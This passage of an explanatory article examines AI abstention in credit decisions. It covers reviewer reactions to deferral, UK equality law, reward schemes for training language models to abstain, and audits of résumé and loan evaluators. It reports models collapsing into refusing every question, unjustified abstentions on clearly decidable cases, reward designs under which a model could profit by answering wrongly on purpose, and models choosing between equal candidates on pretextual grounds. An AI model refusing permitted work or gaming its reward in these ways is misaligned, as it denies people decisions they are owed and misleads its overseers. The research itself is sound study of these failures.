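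The nurse's situation is closer to the wildlife study in one respect, because the reviewer would get no score at all instead of some predictions with gaps between them. It is worse in another, because most creditors already require a score before they will lend, so a loan officer has a reason to treat a missing score as a "no".

Suppose the lender's reviewers reacted as the clinicians did. Of 100 newcomers, 85 would repay. Reviewers would wrongly refuse about 26 of those 85 at an error rate of 31%, and about 36 at 42%. The wording of the handover could therefore change the outcome for about one newcomer in ten.

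A handover can also change how people treat the scores they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people a series of financial decisions and an AI adviser. For roughly half of them, the adviser occasionally displayed "No advice available". Instructions had told these participants that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. Among people who considered themselves financially expert, this raised acceptance of later advice from 38% to 53%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

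The experts in that experiment gained by listening to the advice because it was always sound. A loan officer might not gain, because when a model abstains on some cases, its remaining scores for a minority group can be no better than a coin flip, as in the earlier example.

How often the model abstains may also matter. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that people may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence. If so, a detector that raises hundreds of false alarms would lower reviewers' opinion of the sound scores as well as waste their time.

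### What UK law prefers

The lender could show the score with a warning instead of withholding it. *Unequal Uncertainty* compares these two responses under UK law. It calls withholding the score "selective abstention" and putting a yellow flag next to an uncertain prediction "selective friction".

Its main objection is that abstention splits applicants into two tracks. Some get a decision made with a model's help, while others wait for a loan officer to decide without it. Predictions tend to be less certain for under-represented groups, so more of their members end up on the second track, where decisions take longer and depend more on which officer handles the application.

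This may be unlawful. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The lender can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, which here would be avoiding wrongful decisions based on uncertain predictions. The lender would need evidence that unaided officers make fewer mistakes and that less discriminatory options, such as recalibrating the model or flagging the score, would not work.

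Race under the Act includes nationality and national origins, so a newcomer might well be able to bring such a claim. A claim of direct discrimination would be harder to make, because a model's uncertainty depends on many things besides a person's group. *Unequal Uncertainty* describes itself as the first legal analysis of these methods in the UK, so it argues what courts should conclude rather than reporting what they have decided.

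The paper finds flagging legally preferable because every applicant goes through the same process and the reviewer loses no information, but it leaves open whether flagging leads to better decisions. Its main concern is a case where the model predicts, with some doubt, that an applicant will repay, and the flag prompts a prejudiced or nervous officer to refuse. The paper cites a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence that most lenders' overrides are either no better than random or favour people already advantaged. That study examined judges' bail decisions, so it is weaker evidence about lenders than the paper implies.

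Reviewing a flag can also become a formality. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, certain safeguards for automated decisions, including the right to human intervention, apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the original decision, so a lender has an incentive to have somebody glance at the flag and approve the score. *Unequal Uncertainty* recommends guarding against this by logging the model's uncertainty, whether it triggered a flag, and whether and why the reviewer agreed with the prediction.

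The comparison fits the borrower at 0.65 much better than the nurse. Entropy, the paper's measure of uncertainty, is 0.93 for the borrower and 0.72 for the nurse, so with a threshold of 0.9 the system would flag the borrower's score and present the nurse's as reliable. The lender could fix that by basing the flag on the blank history. But the argument about lost information would still fail for the nurse, because it depends on the uncertain score containing information about the person. The borrower's score reflects how people with ten on-time payments behaved, while the nurse's reflects how the software fills in blanks.

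### Why a visible score is hard to ignore

A warning helps only if people can discount a number after seeing it, which Bondi and colleagues found was difficult. On images the model had misclassified, people who saw its prediction without a warning were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 50.6% in the other conditions. A wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points relative to no message, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1.

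Bondi and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the same images being hard for both people and the model. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so its prediction could change few answers. When it was wrong, more people disagreed or were unsure, so its prediction could mislead more of them. People were also more likely to move towards the model's prediction when they had little confidence in their own. A loan officer looking at an unfamiliar file would probably have little confidence too.

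Warning people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy from below chance to about chance when its prediction was wrong. But across all images, people who saw both the prediction and the warning were still about three points less accurate than people who saw only the warning.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in hiring. In the experiment, 528 people reviewed 1,526 sets of five résumés across 16 occupations, choosing three candidates from each set to interview. Names and memberships indicated each candidate's race, and the researchers had matched the candidates' work histories for quality. Without AI recommendations, or with recommendations that favoured neither group, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose its members up to 90% of the time.

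Some people followed biased recommendations they considered poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by 13%, so preparation can help somewhat.

The 90% figure probably overstates the risk in an ordinary loan decision. Because the candidates were equally qualified, people lost nothing by following the recommendation, and nothing in the résumés contradicted it. A loan reviewer who saw a good score and a bad bank statement would have a reason to hesitate. But the nurse's file starts out blank, so there too the reviewer would have little to weigh against the score.

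None of these experiments compared a flagged score with a withheld one for a person outside the training data, but they suggest treating the two applicants differently. Evidence supports the borrower's 0.65, so a reviewer should see it with a warning. The lender can first ask the reviewer to record a provisional decision, as participants did in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, to check later how often the score changed the outcome. The nurse's 0.20 has no supporting evidence that a reviewer could use, and a reviewer who sees it may be unable to forget it, so the lender should withhold the number and explain why.

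This puts the nurse on a second track, which *Unequal Uncertainty* warns against. The lender can argue that the first track would give the nurse a decision with no basis. That argument is much weaker if the second track is slow or arbitrary, so the lender needs a deadline for these files and a common standard of evidence.

### A handover note for the nurse's file

A message that says only "The model defers to you" leaves the reviewer to guess why. *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI system for policy research, describes a fuller reply, "reasoned abstention", in which the system states that the evidence is insufficient, briefly explains why, and suggests where to look next. Some users still thought this showed that the system was limited, not that it was being appropriately cautious.

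A note for the nurse's file could read as follows.

> This application needs your decision because we have no usable score for it. The applicant arrived eight months ago and has no domestic credit history, and the model learned only from borrowers with at least two years of records. The score rested on one real fact, the applicant's steady job, and on a zero that the software filled in because the payment history field was blank. The applicant has missed no payments, because none fell due. We withheld the score because the zero made it meaningless. Records of eight months of rent payments and of any loans repaid abroad would help. We have attached what the applicant sent, and if something is missing, it would help to check whether the applicant was able to get it. This handover is not evidence against the applicant, since the model has no evidence that this person is more or less likely to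 repay than anyone else. A missing score is not a reason to refuse. We need your decision and the evidence for it on record within five working days, and the applicant should be told why if you need longer.

The note gives the reasons for the handover but not the score. Knowing that the score was low could still influence the officer, so the note also avoids words such as "low" and "high-risk". The lender should keep the 0.20 in its records in case the nurse exercises a right to an explanation or a regulator asks for the score.

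The sentence about what the handover means is the one most likely to fail. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians confirmed almost the same statement before they saw any deferrals, and still missed more treatments. The lender can reinforce it by requiring a reason on the form for every refusal and not accepting "no score" or "no credit file" as one. The reviewer then has to find a reason in the evidence, such as a late rent payment or an income too small for the instalments.

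The form should also let the reviewer answer that the evidence is insufficient. Otherwise an officer who can't read a foreign bank statement will have to guess, replacing the model's unsupported answer with their own. If the reviewer finds the evidence insufficient, the lender could send the file to a colleague who has handled foreign records or offer a smaller loan.

The lender can test the wording without waiting for loans to fall due. It could randomly attach either this note or a bare "no score available" to each newcomer's file and compare how often reviewers refuse. A difference would show that the wording affects decisions, but the lender could learn which group of reviewers was right only from repayments.

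## Training a language model to respond this way

A few lines of code can check whether a payment history is blank. But a language model that reads the nurse's whole application, including letters and bank statements, will encounter gaps that no programmer listed in advance. It has to recognise them and then ask for evidence or defer, but ordinary training tends to teach it to guess.

### Why guessing pays

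On an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a student who doesn't know the answer should guess, because a guess can't lower the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers put language models in the same position. They proved that under this grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and developers want their models to do well on benchmarks.

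Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-five chance of guessing right on each of the others. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it gets 60 points. If it guesses, it averages 68 points and 32 wrong answers.

The problem begins in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit it doesn't know, but exam-style grading discourages this.

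A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, and k the penalty if it is wrong. Answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make the model answer only above a chosen confidence t, the developer sets k/(1 + k) = t, which gives

k = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, the model that guesses scores −28 points on average, while the one that answers "I don't know" still scores 60.

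This is Chow's rule with losses measured in exam marks. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the threshold in the instructions. People then don't have to agree on a single correct penalty, and one model can serve users who tolerate different amounts of error.

The rule still can't correct a model's unsupported confidence about the nurse. Penalizing the model for wrong predictions about newcomers would soon make it less confident, but the lender can't do that without knowing whether newcomers repaid their loans.

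### How well models abstain

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information. The main measure was *recall*, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. Caveats and requests for clarification counted as abstaining. (A language model did the counting, and was right about 88% of the responses that people checked.)

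Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions nobody can answer to nearly zero on MediQ, the collection of incomplete patient descriptions. Of the 20 datasets, MediQ is the most similar to the nurse's application, because the missing facts concern a particular person and somebody could supply them. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models' recall was 24% lower on average. The reasoning models often made up the missing fact, much as the lender's software filled in a zero for the nurse. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper, similarly found that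 reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

The developers of one family of models released a copy after each stage of training, so the stages could be compared. Training on example answers and human preferences improved abstention in most situations but worsened it when the question lacked necessary context, perhaps because the examples included few such questions. A final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention overall, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

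All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't describe current ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) suggests that part of the problem remains. About 75% of the wrong answers in that study contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so a hedge was only a weak warning (AUROC 0.56). When models answered questions that lacked necessary information, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 answers. A loan officer therefore can't infer from the tone of a fluent assessment of the nurse that the evidence was adequate.

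### Teaching by example

Developers can try to improve abstention by fine-tuning a model on examples, by rewarding it for abstaining, or by leaving the model unchanged and withholding its least confident answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared these approaches on the same three models and three sets of factual questions.

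One fine-tuning method is called R-Tuning. The developer asks the model questions with known answers, labels the ones it can't answer as cases for abstention, and trains the model to reproduce these labels. This requires no theory of uncertainty, but the labels describe what the model could answer when it was tested, and further training can make them out of date.

R-Tuning taught the models to abstain, but not very well. On average, 29% of the answers they still gave were wrong. Zhang and colleagues also took the original models, which had no training in abstention, and kept their most confident answers, as many as the R-Tuned models had given. Of those, 25% were wrong.

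Fine-tuning can also be a first step. *Abstain-R1* (2026) fine-tunes a small model on examples of abstention, then uses rewards to teach it to abstain and to follow a refusal with a clarification. The second stage took the equivalent of about 20 hours on a single data-centre chip. A lender could easily afford that, but would probably find it much harder to obtain good examples.

### Rewarding abstention

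In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A method called TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. The training data are questions with known answers.

Researchers disagree about how much control the reward gives a developer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining could substantially cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, and describes the size of the reward as a direct means of control. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by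 less than five percentage points. Lowering the reward for abstaining didn't always make the model answer more questions.

A model can also learn to refuse everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose training includes so many hard questions that answering all of them would lose points overall. Each penalty makes the model less likely to answer even easy questions, because it uses much of the same machinery for every question. Once it has nearly stopped answering, it almost never earns a reward that could reverse the change.

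Developers usually add a second penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should prevent this, but the penalty weakens as the model stops answering. If the model answers with probability s, the gradients from the reward and from this penalty are both multiplied by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 0.5 and about 0.001 when s is 0.001. Meanwhile, the average score rises from a negative number to zero, which looks like progress.

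Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a small language model. They tracked 500 questions it could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from nearly 1 to under 0.01, even though it still answered correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. When the researchers removed the rewards and penalties for the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1. A larger model also collapsed, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

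A common training algorithm causes another problem because it scores each response relative to the other responses to the same question. If a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the algorithm rescales the scores so that the size of the penalty no longer matters, and the model behaves as if the penalty were 1. A developer who set the penalty at 4.5 to get a threshold of 0.82 would get 0.5 in these cases.

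Still, rewards for abstaining have reduced errors without runaway refusal in two methods, TruthRL and *TIAR* (2026). Che and colleagues point out that both use a penalty of 1, which the rescaling leaves unchanged, and that their training questions may not be hard enough to cause a collapse. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent collapse by making the reward for refusing depend on the question. The reward is roughly 1 minus the model's estimated chance of success, with a deduction when the model refuses too often. But the lender has no estimate of the model's chance of success for the nurse.

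Che and colleagues' own solution is to make the model answer every question during training and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability q, it earns most by reporting c = q. The developer chooses a threshold only after training, and the software withholds answers below it.

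The first term removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and honestly reports 30% confidence would get an average reward of 0.79, but it could get 1 by giving deliberately wrong answers and reporting zero confidence. With the first term, the honest model averages 1.39, which is more than the 1 it would still get for deliberately wrong answers.

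In the small model, this raised accuracy from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions above the confidence threshold from 47% to about 80%. But the researchers read the model's confidence from its internal activity with a separate program, so they didn't test whether the model could express it in words. All their language-model experiments used short factual questions and models from one family.

### Better answers or better abstention?

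Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer mistakes, but it may not be better at recognising them. The second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared methods at the same coverage.

They also trained each model purely for accuracy, with no reward for abstaining, and then withheld its least confident answers. To measure confidence, they used a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The table gives the average percentage of wrong answers among those each system gave. Each row compares systems at the coverage of the method named on the left. (UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts its rewards during training to prevent collapse.)

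| Abstention method | Model trained to abstain | Original model with a threshold | Model trained for accuracy, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL was the only one of the three to beat the original model with a threshold, and Zhang and colleagues examined why. About 84% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 85% for a threshold based on whether the original model's repeated answers agreed. TruthRL was no better at abstaining than this threshold, but it had a lower error rate because its training had also corrected more answers than it had spoiled.

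The accuracy-trained models had a slightly lower error rate than TruthRL on average, but only because of the one reasoning model in the study. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was 0.3 points lower across its three versions. A stronger reason to use a threshold is that a lender can change it without retraining the model. Accuracy training sometimes weakened a model's own signals of confidence, so developers should refit the probe afterwards.

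For the nurse, a threshold has the same weakness as Chow's rule, because the lender could fit a probe only on borrowers whose outcomes it knows.

### What is different about judging people

The researchers above could look up the right answer to every question, but the lender has no right answers about newcomers because of the selective labels problem. It can instead label each file by whether it contains enough evidence. Experienced loan officers can tell that a file lacks proof of income without knowing whether the applicant would repay. But the model will learn the officers' standards, including any tendency to demand more proof from foreigners.

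A model can also learn to abstain for the wrong reason. Suppose the lender collects 1,000 past applications, and officers label 200 of them as having insufficient evidence. Of these 200, 160 come from people with foreign names, as do 40 of the other 800. A model that abstains whenever the applicant has a foreign name, regardless of the evidence, will match the officers' labels 92% of the time. Training would reward this shortcut, and the lender might be satisfied with the result. Something similar could happen with disabilities if applicants who mention one often have gaps in their employment records.

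"Abstain" is also too broad a target. The nurse's file needs more documents, whereas a file with two contradictory documents needs a person to investigate, and a model that learns one response for both can't indicate which is needed. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories "correct, incorrect and I don't know" are incomplete, and that asking a question is another way to express uncertainty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) separates responses that call a question unanswerable for lack of information from other refusals. A lender also needs to specify what should happen next in each case.

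### A small set of matched records

The lender can address these problems by writing the records itself, so that it knows whether each one contains enough evidence. In the loan model used so far, an applicant with 14 on-time payments scores 0.80 with a steady job and 0.69 without one. The cost table sets the approval threshold at 0.75, so the software can approve this applicant only if they have a steady job. The lender can therefore write three versions of the file, one stating that the applicant has a steady job, one stating that they don't, and one that doesn't mention employment.

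| Evidence about the job | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A permanent contract and recent payslips | Score: 0.80 |
| Nothing, because the employment field is blank | Ask for a contract or payslips |
| A contract, but bank statements with no wages for three months | Defer, and describe the conflict |

Each version should be written for both an ordinary applicant, such as a clerk who rents a flat, and an unusual one, such as a stilt-walker who works for a touring circus and lives in a caravan. The stilt-walker with a contract and payslips has sufficient evidence and should get the same 0.80 as a clerk with those documents. The clerk with the blank field should get a request for evidence, despite looking ordinary. A model that reacts only to strangeness will get both cases wrong. The set also needs the other combinations, or the model could learn the opposite shortcut and ask only clerks for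 documents.

The lender then varies identity details while keeping the evidence the same. Combining two names (one common locally and one foreign), two genders, and the presence or absence of a disability gives eight versions of each record. With 20 basic situations, three states of the evidence and two kinds of applicant, the total is 960 records. A foreign name appears equally often with every correct response, so a model that relied on the name alone would be right only a third of the time.

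Files like the nurse's need separate treatment because there is no evidence yet to support any score for a newcomer. The correct response is to ask for rent and foreign loan records, then defer once they arrive. Five such situations in eight versions each would bring the total to 1,000. Some of these applicants should be citizens returning from abroad, so that the model associates the response with the blank history and not with immigration.

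A disability benefit counts as income, so the writer must keep the total income the same when adding a disability. An unusual job belongs in the set only if it gives no reason to doubt the evidence. Files with missing evidence will tend to be shorter, and a model could learn to judge them by length, so the writer should pad some of them with irrelevant documents. Two loan officers should label every situation independently, and the lender should rewrite any they disagree on.

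Che and colleagues' results suggest that the lender shouldn't directly reward the model's choice between scoring, asking and deferring. The model could instead write a short report on every file, stating which relevant facts are present, missing or contradictory and how confident it is that the evidence is sufficient. The lender can reward accurate lists and calibrated confidence because it knows the right answer for each invented record. Ordinary software would then use a fixed rule to choose the response.

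Training should also penalise differences between the eight versions of the same record. If the model's confidence that the evidence is sufficient is 0.95 with a local name and 0.70 with a foreign one, the penalty could be proportional to the 0.25 gap. The correct labels are still needed, because a model that required more documents from everybody would have no gap and so would avoid this penalty.

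Nobody has tested this particular set, and 1,000 invented files may teach a model to recognise invented files. The lender should hold back entire situations, along with some names and disabilities, and test the model on them to see whether it responds the same way to cases it wasn't trained on. Even if it does, it will have learned to recognise when evidence is missing, but not how newcomers repay.

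### What the laboratories' documents say

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. An application from an unfamiliar person is one such situation.

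These values favour telling the lender that the nurse's score has no support. They don't settle how much evidence a score requires, or when a model should ask the applicant for documents and when it should defer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI now tells models to seek clarification as needed. That advice concerns what the user wants, so it doesn't address a clear request from a lender when the evidence about the applicant is unclear.

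A lender may also be able to override the preference for candour. In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, which Mowshowitz discussed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions were "guidelines", the weakest kind of instruction. Context can still override guidelines implicitly. If expressing uncertainty is still a guideline, a lender that tells the model to return one number per file, with no commentary, may get the number without any mention of uncertainty.

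A published rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec. When OpenAI tested the later GPT-5 models against earlier versions, their overall compliance scores were in the mid-to-high 80s.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and judgement than on rules. It asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also tells Claude not to help businesses discriminate illegally against users. That protection may not cover the nurse, because the user is usually the lender who submits the file, not the loan applicant. Claude should still weigh harm to third parties, but the constitution doesn't appear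 to give specific guidance on scoring people who aren't users.

The companies' usage policies deal more directly with decisions about people, but they set rules for customers rather than for the model. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, employment and housing without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires businesses to have a qualified professional review consumer-facing recommendations in similar areas and to disclose that they use AI. Both leave the same gap as Article 22 of the GDPR, because neither requires the reviewer to check whether the model had any evidence about people like the applicant.

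The lender can fill some of these gaps in its instructions to the model. Kirichenko and colleagues found that describing the situations that call for abstention made models abstain more often, without many more needless abstentions. For loan applications, the instructions could read as follows.

> If a fact that could change the decision is missing, ask for that specific fact instead of estimating it. If documents disagree, describe the disagreement and pass the file to a reviewer. Do not treat an unusual name, job, disability or country of origin as missing evidence.

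Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt improves a model's underlying ability to reason about uncertainty. A model could follow these instructions when a gap is obvious but miss subtler ones, or apply them more strictly to some applicants than to others.

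## Auditing how the evaluator treats unfamiliar people

A model that follows its instructions in testing may still treat real applicants unevenly. Unfamiliar people are too few for the lender's overall accuracy to reveal this, so auditors have to look for them deliberately, which they can do in four steps.

1. Remove whole groups from the training data, retrain the evaluator and test it on them.
2. Build synthetic people for whom the auditor knows the correct treatment.
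3. Vary the identity of these people while keeping their evidence the same.
4. Follow real cases past the handover to the final outcome.

The first three steps need no real newcomers, so the lender can finish them before the software handles anybody's application.

### Removing a group from training

The lender can test the whole evaluator the same way it tests its novelty detector, by leaving out a group whose repayment outcomes it knows. Suppose 400 of its past borrowers were self-employed. The auditor deletes their records from the training data, retrains the evaluator, runs it on the 400 as if they had just applied, and compares its decisions with how their loans turned out.

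| Evaluator | People scored | Correct decisions | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the self-employed | 360 | 324 | 90% | 90% |
| Trained without them, version A | 360 | 270 | 90% | 75% |
| Trained without them, version B | 200 | 180 | 50% | 90% |

Version A scores as many people as before but makes two and a half times as many mistakes, so it has failed to detect that these people are unfamiliar. Version B abstains on half of them and stays as accurate as the original on the rest.

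The auditor also has to delete the self-employed from the past borrower data used to build the novelty detector and set the confidence thresholds. Otherwise, the detector will classify them as familiar. The auditor should repeat the test with other groups, such as a region or an age band, because any one group may happen to be easy for the evaluator to handle.

The self-employed borrowers had full payment records, so this test can't show what the software does when the record is blank. To test that, the auditor can delete the payment histories from ordinary borrowers' files before the software reads them. If any of these borrowers gets a score, the missing-data check isn't working.

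Neither test shows how newcomers repay. The lender has repayment records only for people it accepted (the selective labels problem), so it can only remove groups made up of those people, and the evaluator may do worse on people the lender has always refused. With a commercial language model, the lender can remove a group only from the examples it supplied, not from the developer's training text, so the synthetic tests matter more.

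### Building people with a known right answer

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, used synthetic job applicants to test nine language models. They listed the required and preferred qualifications in 186 job descriptions and, for each job, generated a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They made weaker versions by deleting one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. A candidate who has all of another's qualifications and at least one more is better qualified, so the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

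They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates by rewording a résumé and adding different demographic signals to each copy. The signals marked a candidate as Black or white and as a man or a woman, either through a name or something more explicit, such as an award from a professional association for that group. A model could choose one candidate or abstain, and abstaining was the correct response to an equally qualified pair.

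When one candidate was better, the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose that candidate in 96% of pairs on average. Models did worse when the candidates differed by a single qualification. In those pairs, GPT-5 was right 83% to 90% of the time, depending on which model had generated the résumés, and Llama 3.3 70B was right at most half the time.

Most of the errors were *unjustified abstentions*, in which a model declined to choose although one candidate was clearly better. For the median model, these made up 93% of errors. Claude Sonnet 4 had the same share, but it made so few errors that it wrongly abstained on only about 3% or 4% of all pairs.

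When equally qualified candidates were compared with demographic signals present, most models abstained less than 90% of the time, so they often picked a winner when neither candidate was better. They generally did this more when the signals were explicit than when the signals were names. Some models acknowledged that the candidates had equal qualifications and then chose one for "better formatting", although the formatting was similar. With explicit signals, models wrongly favoured white men in 14% of the relevant pairs and the other three groups in an average of 24%, so an auditor shouldn't assume which group a model will favour.

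Synthetic résumés were easier to judge than real ones. Castleman and colleagues took anonymous résumés that people had posted on Reddit and edited the qualifications so that they still knew the right answer for each pair. For software engineering jobs, accuracy was nine percentage points lower on average than with synthetic résumés, and unjustified abstentions rose from about 10% to 20% of pairs. Models also abstained more often on equally qualified pairs, where abstaining was correct, so the real résumés seem to have made them more cautious in general.

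The wording of the instructions could also matter. Rephrasing them had a small effect on average, but when a person rewrote the prompt, one model, Gemma 3 12B, wrongly abstained on 31% of pairs, up from 4%. An auditor should therefore use the lender's exact instructions.

The "known" answers need checking too. Seven of eight models abstained on one pair and were marked wrong. One candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education, but the job description asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience". The second candidate may therefore have met the requirement, and the models may have been right to abstain. Castleman and colleagues checked a sample of 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors. A lender with a few hundred synthetic files can have people check every one.

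### Adapting the test to unfamiliar people

In Castleman and colleagues' test, abstaining meant that two candidates were equally qualified, not that either was unfamiliar or that evidence was missing. A model could recognise every tie and still give the nurse a confident 0.20. Their results show that models have trouble knowing when to abstain, but not how models treat people like the nurse.

The lender should test single files instead of pairs, and the correct response should depend on the evidence. The matched training records about the stilt-walker and the clerk already work this way, but the auditor needs situations that the model hasn't trained on.

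An abstention is then unjustified if the evaluator withheld a score when it had enough evidence for a sound one. The auditor should also count the opposite error, giving a score without enough evidence. Suppose the results for 200 files are as follows.

| | Ordinary applicants | Unusual applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Files with enough evidence | 50 | 50 |
| Unjustified abstentions | 3 (6%) | 15 (30%) |
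| Files with a decisive fact missing | 50 | 50 |
| Scored anyway | 20 (40%) | 5 (10%) |

This model's output depends on how unusual an applicant is. It requires too much from the stilt-walker and too little from the clerk. A count of abstentions would show 33 for ordinary applicants and 60 for unusual ones, but not that the model treats both groups wrongly.

The percentages in the table are shares of the files on which each error was possible. Castleman and colleagues' 93% is instead the share of errors that were abstentions. That measure suits their question but is a poor target for a lender. A model with ten errors in 1,000 files, all abstentions, would score 100%, while a much worse model with 300 errors, half of them abstentions, would score 50%.

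Castleman and colleagues argue that a model making high-stakes decisions should prefer abstaining to choosing wrongly, because a wrong choice denies a qualified person an opportunity. That preference is reasonable only if a person who gets no score is then reviewed competently rather than refused.

### Changing the identity and nothing else

In the third step, the auditor gives the evaluator two versions of each file that differ only in details of the person's identity, such as a local name in one and a foreign name in the other. Suppose there are 200 such pairs, all with enough evidence for a score.

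| Response to the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores both versions | 170 |
| Abstains on both | 10 |
| Abstains only on the foreign name | 16 |
| Abstains only on the local name | 4 |

The evaluator abstains on 13% of files with foreign names and 7% of files with local ones. Its responses differ in 20 pairs, and in 16 of those it abstains only on the file with the foreign name. If the name made no difference, each of the 20 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen only about 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation.

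Because a language model's answers can vary between runs, the auditor should also submit some identical files twice to measure how often the answers change. If 10% of responses change between identical files, then a 10% change between files that differ only in the name is no evidence that the name mattered.

The result also depends on the kind of answer the auditor asks for. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four language models judge 210 résumés for 14 jobs in several ways. When qualifications changed, scores from 0 to 100 changed most often and pass/fail judgements least often. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. When the models compared two résumés, they chose the stronger candidate more often if that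 résumé came second. When it came first, two of the four models chose it less than half the time.

The lender therefore can't rely on an audit that uses comparisons to approve an evaluator that gives scores. It should test both the type of output it uses and the final decision. A foreign name might lower a score by 0.03 without changing any decision in the test, but the same drop would take a real applicant from 0.77 to 0.74, below the approval threshold of 0.75.

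### Following real cases to the end

The first three steps test the software, but applicants are affected by the decision the whole process produces. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out that hiring often involves several connected tools and human decision-makers, so an audit of one tool in isolation is incomplete. The same is true of lending. A justified abstention can still lead to a bad decision, as it did when the clinicians missed more treatments after a model deferred to them.

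The auditor should calculate five measures for each group, because Jones and colleagues found that abstention can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for one group.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cases scored, divided by all cases | All four steps |
| Selective accuracy | Correct decisions, divided by scored cases with a known outcome | Removed groups, and real loans that have fallen due |
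| Unjustified abstention | Abstentions on cases with enough evidence, divided by all such cases | Synthetic files, and a second reading of real ones |
| Time to decision | Median days from application to final answer, including open cases | Real cases |
| Abstentions that end as refusals | Abstentions that end without a loan, divided by all abstentions | Real cases |

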